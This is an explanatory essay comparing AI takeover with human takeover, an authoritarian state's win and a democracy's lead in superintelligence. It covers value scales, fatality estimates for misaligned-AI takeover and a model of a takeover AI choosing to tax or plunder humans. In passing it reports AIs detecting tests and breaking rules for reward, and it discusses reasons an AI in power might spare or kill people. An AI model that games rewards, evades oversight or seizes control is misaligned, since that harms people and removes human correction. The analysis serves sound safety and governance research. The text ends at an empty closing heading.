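# Comparing AI takeover with an authoritarian actor or a single country reaching superintelligence first

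## The outcomes being compared

If companies or governments build AI far more capable than any human, whoever controls it may also control economies, armies and eventually the direction of civilisation. Writers on AI safety and governance have described several ways this could happen. The AI systems might take control themselves. One person or a small group might use them to rule everybody else. An authoritarian state might build such AI first, or a democratic country might pull so far ahead that other countries have to accept its decisions. Attempts to rank these outcomes are recent, and many are research notes and forum posts. The ranking matters for choices people already face, such as whether a country should run a higher risk of losing control of its AI to stay ahead of a rival.

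Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, and a wide variety of goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The developers may learn which goal they instilled only when the system meets a situation unlike its training.

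An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. It might take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's total rivals that of humans, overall research effort would grow much faster, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began. Diminishing returns could slow or stop the loop.

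As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that AI coding agents are crucial to AI engineering and that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047; many people now expect that within a decade. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and some knowingly break rules to get reward. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing to superintelligence yet.

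### One story with four endings

Suppose an American company automates its AI research and has superintelligent systems within a year, while its nearest competitors in the United States and China have none.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. For example, a company's tests might fail to detect that its AI systems have goals of their own. The systems cooperate until the company, its customers and the armed forces depend on them. Then they stop following instructions, and nobody can switch them off.

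In another, the AI systems obey perfectly, but the chief executive or the president has secretly made them loyal to one person and uses them to push aside every institution that could object. This is human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to gain control of the world without legitimate consent.

In another outcome, a project under an authoritarian government overtakes the company. Rulers whose own citizens cannot vote them out could then dictate to other countries as well.

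Finally, the American government might keep the systems under lawful control and continue to hold elections, while the country moves so far ahead that nobody abroad can refuse its demands. Americans would still have a vote in what happens, but the rest of humanity, well over 90% of people, would not.

In each outcome, an AI or a human actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* for advantages great enough to bring complete world domination. Later writers differ on what losses the holder might suffer in achieving it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), describes a holder who could neutralise its opponents with little loss or risk to itself. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute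 for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly get its way, but it might lose cities if some of an opponent's nuclear weapons survived. Only an overwhelming advantage would let it succeed with almost no losses. Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap. Whether any gap could overcome nuclear deterrence is disputed.

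Some experts expect none of these outcomes. In the view that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, AI does much of the work humans now do without giving anyone the power to dominate or destroy the world. The comparison matters only to someone who thinks the more drastic outcomes have some chance of happening.

The baseline is shared control, in which many people and countries keep real influence over the future. Control need not be shared fairly, so today's world qualifies. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it.

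### What it means to lose power

All four endings leave most people with less power than they have now, though the kind of power they lose can differ. Adam Bales's 2025 philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three losses. Domination means living under someone's illegitimate power. A ruler who can disregard the interests of the ruled disempowers them, but a basketball coach does not disempower the players, because they consent to the coach's power and gain from it. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that humanity, as a species, loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

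These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People in this scenario could live well and still have no say in nearly everything that happens.

The last of the three definitions, disenfranchisement, matters for the ranking because Bales counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence over civilisation. A human takeover would dominate almost everyone, and might incapacitate them too, but it would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense. Much of the disagreement between people who fear human takeover more and people who fear AI takeover more is about how much it matters that one human has a say rather than none.

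Bales also argues that AIs could seek power without humans losing it. The usual argument that AIs will seek power concerns the capacity to get things done, since money and technology help with almost any goal. One party can gain that capacity without another losing it, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and leaves other people healthier. Bales therefore needs further premises to conclude that power-seeking AIs would do serious harm, most importantly that some AIs have goals of vast scope. A trading system with the goal of making ever more money, with no limit of time or method, has a reason to take everything, unlike one whose only goal is to give sound advice on one trade in the next minute.

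Domination requires even more specific conditions. The AIs must be strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to want human labour or fear human interference, and force must serve them better than trade. An AI that only wanted the resources people live on could devastate humanity by taking them, without ruling over anyone. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the strongest assumptions about AI hold, but finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is personally sceptical that a takeover will come. "AI takeover" therefore covers a wide range of futures, from extinction to a comfortable life without influence, and anyone who ranks it as a single outcome has already made a choice among them.

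### Where the outcomes run together

The four endings look distinct because the story specifies in advance whether anybody controls the AI, which experts disagree about. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the first holder of superintelligence to dominate the world largely agree with people who expect humanity to lose control, and perhaps die out, on how fast and how far AI will advance. The two groups disagree about whether the operators could keep the system under control. A government could therefore believe it is winning the race when an AI takeover has already begun.

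A country's lead in AI can also lead to one person's rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to stay ahead in AI, partly because he feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues share this fear but argue that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma in which AI that escapes human direction threatens a catastrophic takeover, while AI that faithfully follows human direction gives unparalleled power to whoever directs it.

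Hadshar's invented scenario fits several labels at once. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI automates AI research. The government, fearing China, merges all American AI development into one project under an oversight council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while others have stagnated. Executives of Apex and one other company could now seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options, and their security protocols determine what information reaches the other members. A democratic country is far ahead, and a handful of people run it through AIs whose loyalties outsiders cannot check. Elections might even continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit that published the profile, Hadshar describes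 voters picking whichever candidate offers the best handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

People could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and striking, and because these systems need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work. Labour has received around 60% of US income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for one another.

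If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight lose out to firms that do not. Workers lose their wages, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion, which weakens resistance to replacing more of them. This can happen even if every AI does just what its owner asks. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while deciding less and less. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Humans lose their influence as they would in an AI takeover, but gradually, so there is no moment of takeover to prevent. If a few owners keep control of the AI economy, the same process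 ends in rule by a small group.

Because of cases like these, Hadshar sees no clean distinction between human and AI power concentration, and does not find it obvious that one is much worse. Hadshar has observed that some people who work on the subject treat human takeover as a risk of its own, while others regard it and AI takeover as forms of a single problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the two separately. How the two compare depends largely on what one objects to. If the objection is to any single party deciding for everyone, it hardly matters whether that party is a person or a machine. The difference could be enormous if the objection is to what the winner does with its power, since a dictator and a misaligned AI may have very different goals.

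### How likely, how bad, how preventable

Arguments about these outcomes often fail to separate three questions: how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be if it happened, and how far effort can change it. Bales addresses the first and says little about the second, noting only that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, instead supposes that a takeover has happened and asks which kind would be worse. Davidson leans towards human takeover being worse, in what Davidson labels a rough research note. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to think human takeover is more likely than AI takeover, or to worry less about misaligned AI.

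Delaney calculates the value of the United States racing to superintelligence alone by multiplying the chance of solving alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) by the value of a future the United States dominates. The value of a joint slowdown with China is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the two countries share. If, for illustration, slowing down raises the chance from 50% to 75%, racing is better only if the American-dominated future is worth more than one and a half times the shared one. For someone who thinks extra time barely helps, a slight preference for American dominance is enough to favor racing. Delaney treats the danger of a nuclear war along the way as a separate scenario. The calculation also assigns zero value to a failure of alignment, so anyone who thinks a future under misaligned AIs might have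 some value, or might be far worse than nothing, has to add a term for it.

Hadshar assesses the scale of extreme power concentration separately from its solvability, because an outcome can be likely and terrible even when working on it would achieve little. The scale seems potentially very large. Hadshar is unsure about solvability, because so few people have tried to reduce the risk (a few dozen were working on it as of September 2025) and the forces pushing towards concentration might prove too strong to stop. The profile places the risk among the world's most pressing problems but advises most readers to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, since badly executed efforts could backfire.

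## Putting the outcomes on one scale

Anyone who has to accept more of one risk to reduce another needs to know how much worse one outcome is than the other. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The scale is easier to read as 0 to 100. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and nothing of moral value replaces it. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. Futures worse than extinction get negative numbers.

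The other outcomes get their values from gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a mild dictator's permanent rule and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The dictator's future is then worth 30 points to that person. If the same person is indifferent between certain extinction and a coin toss between the best future and some dystopia, the dystopia is worth −100. The method only works for people who can consistently compare any two gambles. MacAskill leaves out moral views that treat certain outcomes as impossible to compare.

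A world can be good and still score low. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. Their intuition puts this world above 10 points, since they would choose it for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would score almost nothing, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that such scores make a future sound barren when its joy and freedom might far exceed anything people have known.

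### Survival multiplied by quality

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. Survival means getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 points, MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80% and the value of a surviving future below 10 points, and uses 80% and 10 as an illustration. These figures give the future an expected value of 8 points. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10, a gain of 2. Making every surviving future the best feasible one, without reducing the risk, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures from 10 points to 12.5 would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 80% of 12.5 is 10.

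The arithmetic is right, but the ratio varies widely with the inputs. MacAskill gives the first three cases below. The fourth comes from *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by Forethought, the research organisation that published the essays. The last two assume that surviving futures are better than MacAskill expects.

| Chance of survival | Value of a surviving future | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from removing all shortfall in quality | Ratio |
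|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

The two gains are equal when the percentage chance of survival equals the value of a surviving future in points. Otherwise, the problem with the lower number is larger. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends only on the judgement that the value of surviving futures, in points, is lower than the percentage chance of survival. Someone who expects a common-sense utopia, and gives it 80 points, has no reason to agree. The gains also don't account for how far effort can reduce each problem.

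Forethought gives a reason to think that even 2 points overstates the gain from removing all risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world faces a 2% risk of catastrophe and would be worth 19 points if it survived. A badly run world faces a 38% risk and would be worth 1 point. The average risk is still 20%, and the average value of survival is still 10 points. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the futures saved by preventing them are worth only 1.9 points on average. Removing all risk therefore gains 0.38 points instead of 2. The gain could instead be more than 2 points if the same technical facts made AI takeover more likely and good futures better, though Forethought finds that less convincing.

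There is also a problem with the 72 points. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect surviving futures to score low partly because value may depend on many factors multiplied together, such as how a society treats digital minds and whether it allows enough diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 3 points. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on their summary, objected that if value is so fragile, people who fix one factor will still get others wrong. They might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Shulman sees more to gain in protecting worlds already heading for a very good outcome, for example by preventing a permanent, capricious dictatorship, whether AI or human. MacAskill replied that his objection holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that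 some efforts might improve all the factors together.

The calculation also depends on whether preventing AI takeover counts as improving survival or quality. MacAskill counts takeover by misaligned AI among the futures worth roughly zero, so preventing it improves survival, while preventing human concentration of power improves quality. Forethought concedes that on many views an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, and counts any future within a tenth of a point of zero as non-survival. One participant in the *Discussion thread Existential Choices Debate Week* instead put AI risk almost entirely under quality, because intelligence from Earth would survive even if every human died.

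Suppose the whole 20% risk is from AI takeover. Preventing it gains 20% of the difference in value between an ordinary surviving future, worth 10 points, and the future the AIs would create. That is 2 points if the AIs' future is worth 0, 1 point if it is worth 5, and 4 points if it is worth −10. If it is worth 15, preventing takeover loses 1 point. Multiplying the chance of survival by the quality of surviving futures cannot show whether AI takeover is worse than human takeover, because this method assumes a value for AI takeover and averages human takeover into the quality of surviving futures.

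### If futures are either near-best or nearly worthless

On one influential view, these differences hardly matter. Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This makes sense if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, and nobody can bring about one in between. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an essay that rejects the view, describes its popular version, in which someone builds an incredibly powerful AI and either everyone dies because nobody has solved alignment, or the result is roughly utopia.

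If this is true, an AI takeover that leaves the universe empty and a totalitarian regime that never ends both score about zero. Preferring one to the other would be nearly pointless, and only their probabilities would matter. A dictatorship that eventually developed into a near-best society would score the same as shared control. Ranking human takeover would then depend on estimating how often it leads to a near-best society and how often to an outcome worth about zero.

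*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, examines three defences of the view. One is moral convergence, the idea that any sufficiently good civilisation eventually reaches the best form. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care.

Another defence is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, low enough for most surviving societies to get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi argue that, even so, badness has no limit. They imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a gamble that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. Someone who accepts the gamble only if the larger hell has less than a 10% chance is treating ten times the suffering as ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then have a wide range of scores far below zero, instead of all scoring the same. With about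 10²² star systems within reach, a minuscule chance of filling them with suffering could even make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use, so a society that does anything else scores near zero. MacAskill and Assadi set the threshold for "vastly better" at a thousand times better. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly logarithmically, so a large increase in the stimulus produces a much smaller increase in the sensation. Pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

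They have a better argument, which applies even if the best uses are a thousand times better. Different groups might divide space. If people who pursued the best use controlled a third of it, and the rest produced little of value, the future would score about 33. This argument is somewhat weaker for a takeover, where one party controls everything. But a single ruler could still split resources between personal desires and moral aims, which would also give a middling score.

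Uncertainty also weakens the either-or view. Someone who thinks it is as likely as a view on which the value of futures varies continuously should expect some futures to fall in the middle. The either-or view could still outweigh the other if the best futures would be far better under it. But this argument would give even more weight to still more extreme views, without limit, which MacAskill and Assadi see as a reason to distrust the reasoning. The either-or view is too doubtful to justify treating all bad outcomes as equally bad.

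### How the order depends on the moral view

The table gives a plausible ranking of the four outcomes under each of four moral views. The rankings are inferred from what matters under each view, and different facts about the AI or the ruler could overturn any of them.

| What matters most | Plausible order, worst first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | AI takeover; human takeover and an authoritarian state's victory; a democratic country's lead | AI takeover seems likeliest to kill everyone |
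| Total welfare over the long run | No fixed order | The winner's values matter more than its species or constitution |
| Preventing suffering | A cruel or careless human regime may rank below an AI takeover that leaves no feeling beings | An empty universe contains no suffering |
| Self-government or justice in itself | AI takeover, human takeover and an authoritarian state's victory close together; a democratic country's lead somewhat better | People lose their say, even under a kind ruler |

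The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the first two views differ on the value of alignment. Alignment clearly helps the present generation, because AIs that share human preferences would probably keep people alive and improve their lives. Slowing AI down is less attractive on that view, because people alive now would wait longer for the benefits. The total welfare view gives no special weight to human preferences. If AIs that took over were conscious and got what they wanted, their satisfaction would count as much as anyone's, and the author sees no clear reason to expect less welfare from them than from humans. This view is therefore compatible with Davidson's suggestion that human takeover might be worse.

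The rating of an authoritarian victory can also depend on whose welfare is counted. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* accepts that most beings might fare reasonably well in a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, but expects that future to miss out on vastly greater value by cutting off moral progress. Someone concerned with the present generation might rate it fairly high, while someone counting welfare across the universe could rate it close to zero.

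For people who prioritize preventing suffering, the weight they give it can determine whether a future is better or worse than an empty one. MacAskill estimates in a draft that bads such as suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. A future with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be better than an empty one at a weight of 4, but worse at a weight of 10. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks) matter even more to people who prioritize preventing suffering.

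Views that value self-government are the hardest to put on the scale. MacAskill sets aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. If it does, two futures with equally happy people can differ in value because one population chose its institutions and a ruler imposed them on the other. A democratic country's lead then also has a drawback, because most of humanity has no vote there. Some people would go further and refuse to trade political rights for any amount of welfare, so no score can represent their view.

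Even people who agree to count only welfare can disagree about gambles. *Better Futures* compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Each is scored on a scale where a near-best future counts as 100, extinction as 0 and dystopia as −100. On a view with no ceiling on how good a future can be, common-sense utopia gets only a hundredth of a point, so the cautious option scores about 5 and the ambitious one 60. With a ceiling that puts common-sense utopia at 80, the cautious option scores 77 and the ambitious one still scores 60. If there is also no limit on how bad a future can be, the essays' illustrative numbers give the ambitious option about −100,000. Concentrating power and hoping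 that the ruler chooses well is a gamble of this kind.

If someone is unsure which view is right and averages the scores, they are assuming that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption. It implies that if astronomers discovered the universe was a billion times larger than previously thought, the unbounded view would have a billionth of its former influence. Other ways of comparing the views can reverse the choice, and philosophers have not agreed on which to use.

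### Whether the numbers are too speculative

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate such values. In a 2025 forum debate, one writer argued that long-term trajectories are so complex, and the evidence about them so thin, that improving the future's quality is much less tractable than reducing existential risk. Riche quoted this argument and pointed out that AI governance and alignment work are among the most effective ways to improve futures in which humanity survives. That addresses tractability, but it does not make the values easier to estimate.

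Estimation becomes harder still if survival is unlikely. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* considers a 99% chance of extinction. The worlds where humanity survived would be strange, perhaps because terrorists had destroyed data centres or somebody had used AI to stage a coup. Familiar trends would be a poor guide to these worlds, and a policy that helped in one might do harm in another. For example, giving governments more power over AI companies could be good if humanity had survived because governments were unusually wise, but bad if it had survived because reckless governments had started a nuclear war that halted AI.

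The usual reply is that people rank the outcomes whenever they choose between risks, even if they don't write down numbers. MacAskill and Assadi imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. Compared with a future that has neither the risk nor the controls, the expected value is 99% without the world government and 95% with it. The governments have to either form it or refuse. If they form it for the sake of the long-term future, they are acting as if the controls would reduce the value of civilisation by less than about 1%, and if they refuse, they are acting as if the reduction would be larger.

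The same reasoning applies to takeovers. A government that accepts one extra percentage point of AI takeover risk to remove two points of human takeover risk is acting as if human takeover would lose at least half as much value as AI takeover would. It can make this choice with only that rough inequality, which people can debate with evidence, and without knowing whether either outcome scores 3 or 30.

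But a choice can also follow from a promise, a law or a right, in which case it implies nothing about expected value. Moorhouse makes the related point that the option with the highest expected value need not be the right one. A measure that lowers both takeover risks requires no exchange rate between them. Even when a choice does imply a ranking, that ranking may not be well founded. The ratios in MacAskill's and Forethought's examples run from 1.9 to 9,801, too wide a range to establish how much more quality matters than survival. Every ratio is in favour of quality, but only because every example gives surviving futures a lower score than the chance of survival, and a change of moral view can reverse that.

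## What misaligned AIs in control would do

MacAskill's calculation assigns a value of about zero to a future run by misaligned AIs. It leaves out the deaths of people alive at the time, which would barely change a total that covers whole galaxies. It also assumes that the AIs would do nothing worthwhile with the universe. How AIs treat people is a separate matter from what they do with the universe, since they might kill everyone and then build a happy civilisation, or leave people alone on Earth and fill the galaxy with things of no value.

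### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Greenblatt warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative.

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, with no human group controlling them. It is not a takeover if the AIs simply bought the power in deals they mostly keep. Extinction means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. People count as dead if the AIs rewire their brains without consent and turn them into very different people, but not if they agree to live on as computer emulations.

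| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | About 25% die on average, on the same condition |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% die on average |

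Industrial expansion could kill people even if the AIs were not hostile to them. AIs that wanted to build as much as possible, as fast as possible, might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if AIs had all the power and no reason at all to keep humans alive.

But even a very weak reason to keep people alive might be enough. Doing so would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as emulations might use a trillionth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had made a similar argument earlier, pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would pay far more than that to protect the environment, or even to see fictional characters treated well.

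Misaligned AIs might spare humans because they picked up some slight concern for people in training, or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation they meet later, offers them something in return. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive like this at 85%, but thinks it would fail to protect humans about a fifth of the time. The AIs might be in too much of a hurry, several of them might be racing one another and unable to slow down, or they might never act on such a low priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this to about 75% because the AIs might care more strongly or might not want to expand quickly.

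Nearly everything here depends on the 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. This reader argued that training good enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 15% instead of 85%, the chance that a small motive would exist and be enough is only about 12%, though neither the 15% nor the 85% is based on an experiment.

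A small motive to spare people would also do little to protect them during the takeover itself. AIs only slightly stronger than humans might have to kill large numbers of people to win, and failed attempts could kill many more. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict among the AIs, because in a war a side that delays by a few days can lose everything. He estimates around a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

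John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AIs would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths jump. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a middling share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs as coolly as Greenblatt's argument requires, since today's systems often defy people when lapsing into a hallucinatory or malicious persona.

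Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes, including those in which nobody loses control of the superintelligence. If there is a takeover, Levin expects 89% of people to die. The first set of figures gives the same number if only the 29% and the 8% count as takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the 8% (33/37). A bloodless takeover would then be counted in the 63%, so part of the gap between Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% is probably due to different definitions of "takeover".

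In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will almost certainly take over, and they expect no human survivors. In their view, training produces goals that only loosely resemble what the developers wanted. Even an AI that cared about "something about humans" could, with enough power, get more of it from an artificial substitute than from actual people. Humans would also use up matter and energy, and they might build a rival superintelligence.

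Soares doubts that outsiders would pay AIs to spare humans, because they would have countless other uses for their resources. He doesn't rule out a remnant of humanity surviving on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thinks this matters little next to the loss of everything else. Critics respond to the danger of a rival by arguing that several superintelligent police for every human would use far less than a trillionth of such a civilisation's resources. Both sides agree that an AI with no concern at all for humans, and no outside reason to spare them, would kill them. To be nearly certain of extinction, one must therefore be nearly certain that the AIs would not care even slightly about humans. The argument from crooked training makes that plausible but doesn't show that it is nearly certain.

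These estimates assume a takeover, so they can't be compared directly with figures that don't. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. If takeover were the only way for AI to cause extinction, and 25% of takeovers did so, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's figure would imply a chance of takeover above 40% within ten years.

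Greenblatt and Levin both think that moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't change what anyone does. This seems right when deciding whether to work on AI takeover at all, but less clearly right when weighing AI takeover against human takeover. If, for illustration, a human takeover would kill 5% of people, an AI takeover would kill ten times as many on Greenblatt's estimate and about eighteen times as many on Levin's. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would rank AI takeover as worse on either estimate, but how much of one risk they would accept to reduce the other would depend considerably on which estimate they used.

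### Whether AIs would find people useful

Self-interest, as well as sympathy, might restrain AIs in power. A ruler who cares nothing for the people may still spare them because they produce the ruler's income. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this old idea about bandits and kings to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. In its example, the AI wants zinc, say for making paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

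Thompson starts with humans in a strong position and weakens it step by step. If governments can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, humans can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only as much as humans will tolerate. If there is only one AI and humans can't escape it, the AI can either take everything or levy a tax that leaves people some reason to keep working.

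Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people it has ruined, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

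For example, with *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, the AI taxes if its discount factor δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI that enslaved people would feed, heal and educate them if that raised their output.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, but humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, so it pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. The worst result occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

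Some researchers propose training AIs to care only about the short term to stop them seeking power. Thompson concludes that this could backfire, while Greenblatt says that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept deals with humans. Both can be right, because impatience could make a takeover less likely but worse if it happened.

Thompson and Greenblatt also differ on rivalry between AIs, which protects humans only if they have something the AIs want. In Thompson's account, humans benefit from having several AIs because they can take their work from one to another. In Greenblatt's, several AIs in an industrial race are more dangerous than one, because any AI that slowed down for the humans' sake would fall behind.

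The model depends on human work being worth something. Thompson thinks it would be, even to an AI that was better at every task, because of comparative advantage. An AI that makes its own zinc gives up time it could have spent on interstellar engineering, so it gains by leaving the zinc to humans. This holds while the AI's time is scarce. But an AI that can build more computers and robots can make zinc without taking anything away from its interstellar projects, and its only added cost is the extra machines. Humans also take up land and energy. If machines could produce more with that land and energy than humans could ever pay in tax, the AI would gain by removing the humans.

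In Thompson's model, taking everything yields *S* at once and *s* in each later period, while taxing yields *T* every period. Ruined people produce little, so *s* is smaller than *T*. If robots replace them, *s* can be larger than *T*. When it is, no level of patience makes taxing the better choice, and patience makes things worse for humans because it increases the AI's gain from taking everything. With *S* = 10, *T* = 4, *s* = 6 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, an AI gets 40 from taxing forever and 64 from taking everything.

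Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which has little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that humans might bribe it to hold back, and that they would be willing to offer more if the damage were greater. But however much they were willing to offer, people would have nothing to bribe it with if their labour were worthless and the AI could take their property anyway. The model fits a period after a takeover, possibly a short one, when the AIs still rely on human workers. After that, people survive only if the AIs care about them or somebody else pays to keep them alive.

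### Whether some AIs would be good successors

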